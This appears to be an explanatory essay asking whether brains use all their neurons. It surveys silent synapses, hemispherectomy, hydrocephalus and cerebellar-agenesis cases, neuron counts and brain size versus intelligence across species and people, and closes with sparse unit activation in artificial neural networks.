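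The researchers checked this in slices of living tissue by releasing glutamate at one protrusion at a time. All 21 spines (mature protrusions) they tested produced a response in the neuron, but none of the 22 filopodia did. When the researchers removed the magnesium, filopodia responded through their NMDA receptors.

The researchers also found a way to switch silent synapses on. They released glutamate at a filopodium and made the receiving neuron fire 10 milliseconds later, repeating this 40 times. Within minutes, the filopodia began to produce ordinary responses. Neither glutamate alone nor firing alone had this effect. The same procedure did not change mature spines, even with more than twice as many repetitions.

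This is the clearest case of unused capacity in the adult cortex, but it is capacity for learning. Vardalaki and colleagues argue that memory needs flexibility to acquire new information and stability to keep it. Easily changed filopodia could provide the flexibility while mature spines protect older memories. *Learning with filopodia and spines*, a later study, models how the two could work together so that a neuron specialises in certain inputs and stays specialised. If a brain turned on all its silent synapses at once, it would add connections that experience had not selected and lose much of its supply of easily trained ones.

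The review *Silent synapses in pain-related anterior cingulate cortex* calls the evidence for this finding strong and says it meets the standards researchers had used to identify silent synapses in young animals, but it asks for more work on whether similar structures exist in other parts of the adult cortex. The presence of silent synapses also does not show how many neurons are idle. Most of the silent synapses that Vardalaki and colleagues studied were on the large neurons of layer 5, which in the mouse barrel cortex is much more active than the layers above it.

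## How much of the brain can a person lose and still think well?

Some people who lost a whole hemisphere in childhood have grown up with ordinary verbal ability, and a few people born without a cerebellum have held skilled jobs. These cases are the best evidence that a person can do without a great many neurons. But doctors have found lasting difficulties in almost everyone they have examined carefully after such a loss, and the most famous patients became known because they did so well.

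### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons remove a hemisphere (a hemispherectomy), or cut its connections to the rest of the brain (a hemispherotomy), to stop severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Most patients are children, and the hemisphere usually already has damage from a stroke around the time of birth, a malformation, or Rasmussen's encephalitis, a disease that inflames one side of the brain. Each hemisphere has about 8 billion cortical neurons, half of the cortex's total but less than a tenth of the whole brain's.

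In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (2019), Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues studied six adults aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere as children. Both scales in the table have a population average of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

| Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
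| Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |

All six patients scored higher on the verbal scale (average about 106) than on the perceptual scale (average 85). Two had perceptual scores in the lowest 5 percent of the population. The patient with the earliest surgery had the lowest scores on both scales, so operating early does not guarantee a good result. His cortex had developed abnormally before birth, which may have mattered more than his age at surgery. Kliemann and colleagues chose high-functioning patients, so the averages don't describe patients in general.

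The researchers scanned the six patients at rest to see which areas became more and less active together. They divided the remaining hemisphere into 200 patches belonging to seven networks found in healthy people. The patches were about as closely coordinated as usual within each network, but coordination between networks was unusually strong, with four of the six patients above the 95th percentile of 1,482 healthy people. This extra coordination could be how one hemisphere makes up for the loss of the other, but six people are too few to settle the question, and a preliminary comparison suggested that the patients with the greatest difficulties had the most of it.

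Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* describes a 2022 study in which Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested 40 patients who had lost one hemisphere. Their median age was about 17. The patients briefly saw two faces, or two words such as "soap" and "soup", and decided whether they were the same. The left hemisphere normally specialises in printed words and the right in faces, but patients did about equally well whichever hemisphere they had lost. Their accuracy averaged more than 80 percent and was less than 10 percent below that of healthy people. That is a good result, but it is less impressive than it sounds because guessing would give 50 percent.

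Patients do worse in less selective studies. Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, tested 22 people who had surgery at a median age of 12. They grouped the patients by whether verbal IQ was at least 10 points higher than performance IQ, which measures nonverbal skills. Typical verbal and performance scores were 85.5 and 64.5 in the group with that gap, and 71.5 and 73.5 in the other group. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the researchers excluded nine of their 34 recruits for being unable to complete the scans.

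Outcomes in daily life vary just as widely. In the surgical series *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, six patients (26 percent) were too cognitively impaired to take part in ordinary social life. The others attended a normal school or one adapted to their physical disabilities, and two finished university. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an online essay on extreme brain loss, cites a 2013 study in which only five of 24 adult patients had paid work. Patients also usually have weakness on one side of the body and lose half their field of vision.

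It is hard to say how much of the impairment comes from the missing hemisphere. Years of seizures may have harmed the remaining one too, in which case comparisons with healthy people exaggerate the effect of losing a hemisphere. Comparing patients before and after surgery can understate it. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a study of 44 patients in which 64 percent had stable cognition after the operation. But a hemisphere that was inflamed and causing seizures may have been contributing little by then, so the result tells us little about the effect of losing a healthy one.

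Hemispheres that have been surgically disconnected also illustrate how neurons can be active without being used. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that a disconnected hemisphere keeps a pattern of activity typical of a resting brain. Its neurons still work, but they can no longer contribute to what the person says or does.

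### Hydrocephalus and the "missing" brain

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the brain's inner cavities and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* (Lewin, 1980), an article in Science, quoted the British paediatrician John Lorber on a student with an IQ of 126, a first-class degree in mathematics and "virtually no brain". Lorber said a scan had shown a layer of tissue about a millimetre thick instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. He admitted the question in the title was only half serious, because "you have to be dramatic in order to make people listen".

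If the layer had been one millimetre thick everywhere, and the skull were a sphere holding 1,400 millilitres, about the adult size, the layer's volume would have been only 60 millilitres, or 4 percent of the space. But Lorber later estimated the student's brain volume at 56 percent of normal, according to *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017). One reason for the difference is that people with hydrocephalus often have enlarged heads, so a thin layer can contain more tissue than it seems to. The estimate also included structures below the hemispheres, and the hemispheres had probably lost a larger share of their volume than the brain as a whole.

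Even 56 percent of the volume does not mean 56 percent of the neurons, because pressure can pack cells more tightly and much of the lost volume may be white matter. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* summarises the anthropologist John Hawks's objections that scanners in the 1970s could not reliably measure a millimetre of tissue and that a normal cortex is only about two millimetres thick. Few if any high-functioning patients have had detailed scans or post-mortems, the essay adds, so nobody knows how many neurons they lacked.

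Lorber's youngest patients are strong evidence that brain tissue can look missing when it is only compressed. Nahm and colleagues describe 54 infants in whom the layer between the fluid and the skull was no more than 10 millimetres thick. After surgeons inserted shunts to drain the fluid, 21 of the infants later showed no sign of hydrocephalus. One boy had a layer of three millimetres at seven weeks and an IQ of 135 at the age of ten. It is much more likely that his brain expanded and kept growing than that it replaced billions of dead neurons.

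Children with hydranencephaly really are born with almost no cerebral hemispheres. Most are profoundly disabled and die within a few years, and *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* found no report of one with normal cognition.

Lorber scanned 687 patients and placed 16 in his most extreme group, in which fluid appeared to fill more than 90 percent of the skull. Half of the 16 had an IQ of 100 or more. Hawks finds this suspicious, because half of healthy people also score above 100, and suggests that Lorber selected unusual cases. But Hawks's claim that Lorber published nothing on these patients after 1980 is too strong, since Nahm and colleagues cite articles from 1983 and 1984. Nahm and colleagues use the cases to question whether brain structure can explain the mind, but the brain volumes in their review make the cases much less mysterious.

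The other famous patient is a French civil servant, a married father of two, who went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Scans showed enormous fluid-filled cavities in his brain. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) reported that his IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95 percent of people, though he is often described as normal. Feuillet told New Scientist that the brain looked at least 50 to 75 percent smaller than usual, but that his team had not used software to measure it.

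A less famous patient is a better example of normal intelligence. Nahm and colleagues mention a 44-year-old woman with very severe hydrocephalus who had an IQ of 98, worked as a government administrator and spoke seven languages. They also warn against a 2012 paper that claimed to report another case. The journal retracted the paper, which seems to have described the French civil servant again.

### People born without a cerebellum

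Someone born without a cerebellum lacks about four-fifths of the usual number of neurons, far more than any hemispherectomy patient loses. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic who had headaches and worsening balance. Scans showed that neither had a cerebellum. Both had slurred speech and had struggled with balance all their lives. The accountant had broken bones in falls, and the mechanic's mother had taken him out of school after fifth grade. The paper gives no intelligence scores, so the patients' occupations are the main evidence of how well they could think.

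The impairments are clearer in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), which describes a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She didn't stand unaided until she was four or walk until she was seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. She never ran or jumped. She had a mild intellectual disability, and was married with a daughter. Of the nine living patients known to Yu and colleagues, one had a normal neurological examination and three had normal mental development.

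Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call it a "neuromyth" that a person can lack a cerebellum and be unimpaired. They write that every well-studied case had both motor and cognitive impairments. Their claim about cognition may be too sweeping. Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, cite the case of a 22-year-old man who had poor coordination but otherwise typical neuropsychological development. They also followed a girl who was missing most of her cerebellum. They studied her from age five to fifteen, and her mild impairments became worse in adolescence. Her cortex was also malformed, so the missing part of her cerebellum may not be the only cause of her impairments.

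People with normal test scores can also have problems that the tests miss. Fiez and Stoodley argue that the cerebellum makes speech and thought faster and smoother and helps people learn, but that most neuropsychological tests were designed to detect damage elsewhere. A patient may pass them and still find it unusually hard to learn new skills. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man who had severe delays in childhood and adolescence but improved over the years.

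These people are the best support for the first premise of the small-fraction version, that higher kinds of thinking need only a small part of the brain's capacity. If the rest of the accountant's brain is normal, she does her job with about 17 billion neurons instead of 86 billion. But nearly all the missing cells are granule cells, which have few synapses, so having a fifth of the usual neurons does not mean she has only a fifth of the usual capacity.

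### Why early loss is different from a stroke

A child who loses the entire left hemisphere can learn to recognise words with the right one, but an adult can lose the ability to read normally after a much smaller injury. People with this condition, called pure alexia, can still speak and write. Researchers usually connect it with damage to a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, the mid-fusiform gyrus. *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, a study of adults who had had strokes towards the back of the brain, found that reading was worse after damage to a strip of the left hemisphere that includes this area.

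The main reason is that a child's brain is less specialised. Bisten and colleagues note that the left hemisphere usually becomes dominant for language before the age of five or six. If the left hemisphere fails before then, language can develop in the right. Language then takes up tissue that would otherwise serve other skills, which researchers call crowding. Crowding would explain why verbal scores often hold up better than perceptual ones. Bisten and colleagues also studied the fibres that link the right hemisphere's counterparts of the language areas in patients who had lost the use of the left hemisphere. Scans suggested that these fibres were more strongly organised in patients whose verbal scores were well above their nonverbal ones.

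Crowding probably does not fully explain the gap between verbal and perceptual scores, because all four of Kliemann and colleagues' patients who had lost the right hemisphere showed the same gap. Their language could have stayed on the left, where it normally is, and their perceptual skills may have been weaker because they lacked the hemisphere that usually contributes more to those skills.

Some compensation depends on overlap between areas that already share a task. In the stroke study, three of the six patients who had trouble only with words had damage confined to the right hemisphere, though their difficulties were milder than those of patients with left-sided damage. The right hemisphere therefore seems to help with reading even in ordinary adults. Overlapping areas are not spare copies of each other, though. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric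 Occipitotemporal Resection* found that children who had lost part of the visual cortex on one side had trouble with faces and objects but not with words. The researchers suggest that people normally use both hemispheres for faces and objects, so losing tissue on either side impairs recognition of both.

The speed of the damage matters, as well as the person's age. Hydrocephalus can develop over years, which gives the brain time to adjust, while a stroke kills tissue within hours. But adults can sometimes adapt even to a sudden loss. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who was high-functioning six years after a massive stroke left him without the use of a hemisphere. His remaining networks showed the same unusually strong coordination that Kliemann and colleagues had found in people who lost a hemisphere as children.

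### What spare neurons may be for

A neuron can be removable and still be useful. Suppose that n neurons all carry the same signal, each with its own random error of typical size s. If the rest of the brain averages their signals, the error falls to

s / √n

If neurons' errors are independent and the brain averages their signals, losing half of the neurons raises the error by 41 percent, and losing nine-tenths roughly triples it. The person can still do the task, but less accurately. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Real neurons share some of their errors, so averaging helps less than these figures suggest.

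Spare neurons can also delay the symptoms of ageing and disease, an effect that researchers call reserve. If a task needs 60 neurons and a person has 100 that can do it, a disease that kills one a year will cause no symptoms for 40 years. Someone who starts with 120 will have another 20 years without symptoms, but may have been no better at the task when young. Parkinson's disease works somewhat like this. By the time a patient notices a tremor or stiffness, a large share of the dopamine-producing neurons that help control movement has already died. Some people also die with the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease without ever having developed dementia. Besides having spare cells, they may have found other ways of doing the same tasks.

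The science fiction writer Peter Watts, a former biologist, used the hydrocephalus cases to make a form of the spare-capacity argument. He wondered what would happen if the mechanism that seemed to let a fragment of a brain do the work of a whole one also operated in a normal brain. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* argues that if this were possible, some illness, injury or drug would probably have triggered it in somebody by now, and people with hydrocephalus should be common among the most brilliant scientists, but they do not seem to be. Hemispherectomy has not produced geniuses either. The highest verbal score among Kliemann and colleagues' patients was 118, which about one person in nine exceeds, and that patient's perceptual score was 86.

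The essay also argues that evolution would have favoured much smaller brains if a twentieth of the tissue worked just as well, because neurons use so much energy. This is a good reason to think most neurons do something worth the energy they use, but it doesn't show that they all make people more intelligent. Some could have been worth keeping because they protected our ancestors against the effects of infections, falls and blows to the head.

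## Would a brain with more neurons, or more active ones, be more intelligent?

A brain with more neurons in its cortex would probably be somewhat more intelligent if its wiring, energy supply and learning kept pace. But the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant has three times as many as a person. Among people, brain volume accounts for only about 6 to 8 percent of the variation in intelligence test scores, and the brains of higher scorers are not consistently more active. This weakens the spare-capacity version of the argument, which assumes that intelligence rises with the number of active neurons.

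### Comparing species

Brain size is a poor guide to how intelligent an animal is. In his Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*, the journalist Douglas Fox points out that a cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, yet the cow isn't any smarter. Biologists tried to correct for this by comparing an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. They reasoned that a big body needs more neurons for routine work such as controlling muscles, and only the surplus is available for thinking. By this measure, a human brain is 7.5 times as large as expected, a bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times as large, and an ox's is half as large.

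Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better predictor of intelligence and needs no correction for body size. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so a big cortex has fewer neurons than its size suggests, but most primate neurons stay small. Fox writes that doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only about 60 percent to its number of neurons, while an owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons.

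The African elephant shows why the region matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, compiled these counts, all made with the soup method:

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
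|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

This measure puts people first by a wide margin, which is its main attraction. It also puts the giraffe level with the rhesus monkey, which would need support from behavioural tests.

The ranking depends on leaving out the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons there for every one in the cortex, but the elephant has about 45. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that the extra neurons help control the trunk. This is plausible, since the trunk has about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle fibre, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*. But people born without a cerebellum usually have some cognitive impairment, so its neurons have some role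 in thinking.

Comparisons between species also cannot separate the effect of extra neurons from the effects of other differences, because only one species is at the top in intelligence. People have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, but they also have language, long childhoods and schools.

### The dispute over whales

Counts from brain slices suggest that some whales have more cortical neurons than people, in which case the ranking would fail. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex of ten pilot whales, about twice the human number. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, concluded that killer whales have even more. They measured neuron density at four sites in the cortex and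 multiplied it by the cortex's volume. Their figures for one adult imply about 43 billion neurons.

Herculano-Houzel's group expected whales to have far fewer neurons. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reported the group's counts in five hoofed species, which suggested that a pilot whale should have only about 3 billion neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the prediction on a minke whale by using the soup method on the right half of its brain and doubling the result. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, while a slice count from 2007 had given 12.8 billion for the same species. Their scaling rule predicts 4.7 billion for a killer whale, about a ninth of what the slice measurements imply.

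They blame the difference on undersampling. The 2007 researchers examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 possible slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This objection is weaker than it sounds. If the sampling is random, the typical error from counting n cells is about

1 / √n

of the total, or 7 percent for 215 cells. Uneven tissue would increase the error, but a small sample should give estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. All ten pilot whales came out between 29 and 46 billion. Nor can differences between regions explain the gap. The slice count implies about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest piece of the minke whale's cortex had only 4,510. One of the methods must have a consistent bias, such as sampling too much from the densest layers or mistaking other cells for neurons.

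Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also criticise Ridgway's group for averaging the cortex's layers equally, although the outermost layer is thick and nearly empty. Equal averaging does inflate the count. But even if this layer made up a third of the killer whale's cortex and all the rest was as sparse as the next sparsest layer, the total would still be about 21 billion neurons, more than the soup method gives for people.

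The soup count could also be biased. If the label that marks neurons failed on most of those in the whale's cortex, the researchers would have counted them as other cells. They argue that their total for other cells, 133 billion, is normal for a mammal's cortex of that size. But 10 billion misclassified neurons would be only about 7 percent of that total, too few to make it look abnormal.

The lower count is still somewhat more convincing because it matched an earlier prediction. But it comes from a single whale, and an old count in a fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, which is between the two sides' figures. The team kept the left half of the minke whale's brain for microscope work, so someone could now count the neurons in the two halves by different methods.

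If the slice counts are right, the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why people are more intelligent than whales. The soup count, if right, removes the best-known exception to the idea that more cortical neurons mean more intelligence, but a whale neuron may still do less than a human one. Minke whale neurons have shorter branches and fewer places to receive signals than giraffe neurons, even though giraffes have much smaller brains. Ridgway and colleagues caution that differences in how researchers preserved the brains may have exaggerated this contrast.

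### Brain size and test scores among people

Researchers cannot count neurons in living people, so they measure brain volume with a scanner and compare it with scores on intelligence tests. They report the result as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The square of r, called the variance explained, is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other.

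In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. They repeated the analysis with many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them, and the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The largest single study, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019), had scans and at least one test score for 18,426 British adults aged 44 to 81.

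| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| First scanner study, in healthy men | 0.51 | 26% |
| 2005 meta-analysis | 0.33 | 11% |
| 2015 meta-analysis | 0.24 | 6% |
| Later reanalysis, healthy adults only | 0.31 | 10% |
| Cox and colleagues | 0.276 | 8% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.24 | 6% |

The early estimates were probably too high, partly because researchers were more likely to publish strong results. The remaining correlation is real but small. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, a correlation of 0.24 means that someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 3.6 points above average. If we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher score, we would be right about 58 percent of the time.

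The volume of the cortex alone is also only weakly associated with general cognitive function. *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, which combined several groups of participants, found an association of 0.178, equivalent to about 3 percent of the variance.

The volume of the cortex is an unreliable measure of how many neurons it has. The review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* explains that cell bodies fill only a small part of the cortex, and most of the rest is axons and dendrites, the fibres that send and receive signals. A larger cortex may therefore have bigger or better-connected neurons rather than more neurons. As a child's cortex grows, its dendrites lengthen and its neurons become less densely packed.

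More branching is not always better, though. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, used the movement of water in brain tissue to estimate how dendrites are arranged. Cox and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that people with sparser and better-organised dendrites may be more intelligent than their volume of grey matter alone would predict.

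Differences between men and women are another reason to be careful. Men's brains are larger by about 1.4 standard deviations. If size had the same effect between the sexes as Cox and colleagues found within them, men would score about six IQ points higher on average. The actual difference is very small or zero, so other features of the brain must make up for the difference in size. A large brain can also accompany poor development. Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Don't Mean Higher IQ* notes that people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average.

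A correlation does not show that larger brains cause higher scores. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* used inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment and found that genes associated with higher cognitive ability also predicted more space inside the skull. Ability might therefore affect brain growth, perhaps through education or health, or the same genes might affect both directly.

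### Do more intelligent people have more active brains?

The first well-known evidence suggested that people who score higher on intelligence tests show less brain activity when they solve problems. Richard Haier and colleagues measured glucose use while people took Raven's matrices, a test in which they complete visual patterns. According to *Alpha Band Resting-State EEG Connectivity Is Associated With Non-verbal Intelligence*, those with higher scores used less glucose. If intelligence depended on how many neurons were at work, they should have used more.

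This led to the neural efficiency hypothesis, that brighter people show less brain activation than others on the same task (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014, *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands*). Several later studies supported it, including some that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. But more able people find the same task easier, so the difference may reflect less effort. A review cited in *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence* concluded that the effect is limited to easy and moderately difficult tasks, and that very able people may use more of their cortex on very hard ones.

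Other researchers have failed to find the effect at all. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* reports no relationship between scores on Raven's matrices and changes in brain activation during a task. The researchers suggest that brain scanners that track blood oxygen may not capture efficiency well, since most studies that support the effect used other methods. *Failure to Replicate Previous Reports of Associations Between Fluid Intelligence and EEG* describes a large study of resting brain activity, with its methods registered in advance, that did not confirm earlier links between intelligence and the complexity of brain signals.

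The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the amount. *Toward a “treadmill test” for cognition* used brain scans of people doing a working-memory task, in which they judged whether each item matched one from a few steps earlier. A statistical model trained on most of the participants was used to predict the general cognitive ability of the rest. The predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the real scores, so they explained 25 percent of the variance, several times what brain volume explains. Higher scorers had more activity in some areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, and less in parts of the default mode network.

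This also helps explain the conflicting results. Basten (2013) warns that correlations across the whole brain can mislead if researchers mix networks that become more active during tasks with networks that become less active. The average may then show no relationship with intelligence even when activity in both kinds of network is related to it. None of these methods counts active neurons, but nothing in the results suggests that increasing activity throughout the brain would make a person more intelligent.

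### The costs of a larger brain

Neurons are useful only if they can communicate, and this gets harder as a brain grows. A human cortical neuron has several thousand synapses, so it can connect directly with only about one in two million of the others. A cortex with twice as many neurons would need four times as many connections to keep that share constant.

The connections would also be longer. Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. If a brain became twice as wide and kept the same delay between its two sides, signals would have to travel twice as fast, so the axons connecting the sides would need to be four times as wide. Each would then use eight times as much energy and take up 32 times as much space. Better insulation could reduce the extra energy and space needed, but real brains mostly have longer delays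 and fewer direct connections instead.

White matter takes up a larger share of larger brains. Across 59 mammal species, its volume scales with grey matter volume to the power of 1.23, so a brain with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. In primates, *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that white matter rises from around a third of cerebral volume in smaller species to 48 percent in humans. Even so, larger primate brains are less connected overall, with longer paths between areas.

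Large brains partly solve this problem by dividing into specialised areas that communicate mostly within themselves. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that this division may just be what a big brain has to do to stay connected, and "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter". Biologists once took the division as a sign of intelligence.

A brain with more neurons would also need more energy. If each neuron used the same amount as now, doubling their number would raise the brain's power use from 17 watts to 34, which would take about 350 extra kilocalories a day. Nearly all of that energy would become heat, and the blood would have to carry it away. Most people today could afford the extra food, but getting it would have been a serious burden for our ancestors. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's article, Herculano-Houzel argues that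 our ancestors could feed brains as large as ours only after they learned to cook, because cooking gets more calories out of food. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend eight hours a day looking for food.

Whales may face the same trade-off with oxygen. Ridgway and colleagues compared a killer whale with a Cuvier's beaked whale of similar body size. The killer whale's brain was three times as heavy, but killer whales dive for only about ten minutes, while the longest recorded beaked whale dive lasted more than two hours. The researchers suggest that a smaller brain leaves more oxygen for diving, though muscles and blood also affect how long a whale can hold its breath.

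Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances, but it would also make them noisier. A neuron produces a spike by opening tiny channels in its membrane, and heat can open a channel at random. One such opening makes no difference in a thick axon, but Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that it can set off a false spike in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. They estimated that the brain's thinnest axons already produce about six false spikes per second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The first figure is hard to reconcile with recordings, since half of the neurons in the rats' auditory cortex fired fewer than three spikes per second in total. But the calculation still shows why neurons cannot keep shrinking.

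Laughlin doubts that these constraints set a fixed upper limit on intelligence. He expects each further increase in size or speed to bring less benefit for the same resources. A machine need not share all of these constraints, because engineers can choose its materials, power supply and size.

### Wiring, learning and culture

Some researchers think that adding neurons was never the main way brains became more intelligent. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026), a perspective article that reports no new experiments, divides mammals into four types: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). It proposes that each type reorganised how the brain sends signals and uses energy.

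Their best evidence for the human type comes from an earlier study of large neurons in the cortex of ten species. In nine, larger neurons had more channels in each patch of membrane, which kept the capacity for electrical current constant per unit of brain volume. Human neurons had far fewer channels than this rule predicts. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved helps power long-distance connections, but this is a conjecture. Their case for whales is weaker. They use the estimate of 37 billion neurons without mentioning the much lower soup count, and they acknowledge that nobody has recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour.

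It is also unclear which features of wiring matter. Fox described small studies, one with only 29 participants, in which people with more direct routes between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory. Larger studies have not supported the general idea. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* found no consistent relationship between intelligence and the overall efficiency of brain networks in four datasets with more than 2,000 people. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports a newer study that also found no such relationship, though the connection patterns of individual regions did predict ability.

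Learning and culture can change test scores a great deal without adding neurons. Werbos and Wack note that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, far too fast for biological evolution to be the cause. If the correlation found by Cox and colleagues were entirely due to size, a rise that large would require brains to grow by about 800 millilitres, more than two-thirds of their present volume, and they did not grow by anything close to that. Psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflects intelligence and how much reflects familiarity with the kind of abstract problem on the tests, but both explanations involve people learning to use the brains they already had.

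Such learning also depends on having a suitable brain. No amount of schooling would teach algebra to a rhesus monkey, which has about a tenth as many cortical neurons as a person. The number of neurons may help explain why people can learn algebra and monkeys can't, but it does not explain why one person learns it and another with an equally large brain does not.

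## Do artificial neural networks use all of their units?

Most artificial neural networks do not use all of their units at once, even though their designers could build ones that do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight language model (one that anyone can download), uses about 4 percent of its parameters on each word. In one comparison, a network with every unit active did only slightly better than networks of the same size that used only some of their units at a time. For a given amount of computation, networks that use all of their units usually do worse than those that don't. This weakens the spare-capacity version of the argument, in which a machine gains its advantage by leaving nothing idle.

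### Units and parameters

The artificial unit began as a simplified neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a neuron is a kind of logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. A modern unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and puts the total through a simple function f:

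output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are called parameters. A common choice of f, called ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. A unit whose output is zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it is the closest equivalent of a silent neuron.

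Artificial units resemble neurons only loosely. Zhou and colleagues call them "oversimplified point neuron models", because a unit adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one point. A real neuron's branches combine signals in more complicated ways, and its response depends on its recent activity. Parameters also differ from synapses. Synapses often fail to transmit, and their strength changes with use, whereas a parameter multiplies its input by the same number every time once training is over. Counts of parameters and units can't be converted into counts of synapses and neurons at a fixed rate.

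### Units that are zero for most inputs

Most of a language model's parameters are usually in its feed-forward layers, which consist of units like the one above. Li, You and colleagues showed in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023) that in a model called T5-Base, only about 3 percent of these units were above zero for a typical input, although nobody had designed the model to work this way.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One used a smooth activation function that almost never gives exactly zero. Others used ReLU, with or without a penalty on activity during training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests.

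| Version | Active units per layer, out of 5,632 | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function | 5,632 (100%) | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 (16%) | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 29 (0.5%) | 2.297 | 46.2% |

The first version had nearly 200 times as many active units as the last, but its accuracy was less than one point higher. Loss shows the effect of sparseness more clearly than accuracy does, because models this small do little better than guessing on some of the tests. A loss of 2.240 is equivalent to choosing among 9.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.297 to choosing among 9.9, so using every unit helps only slightly.

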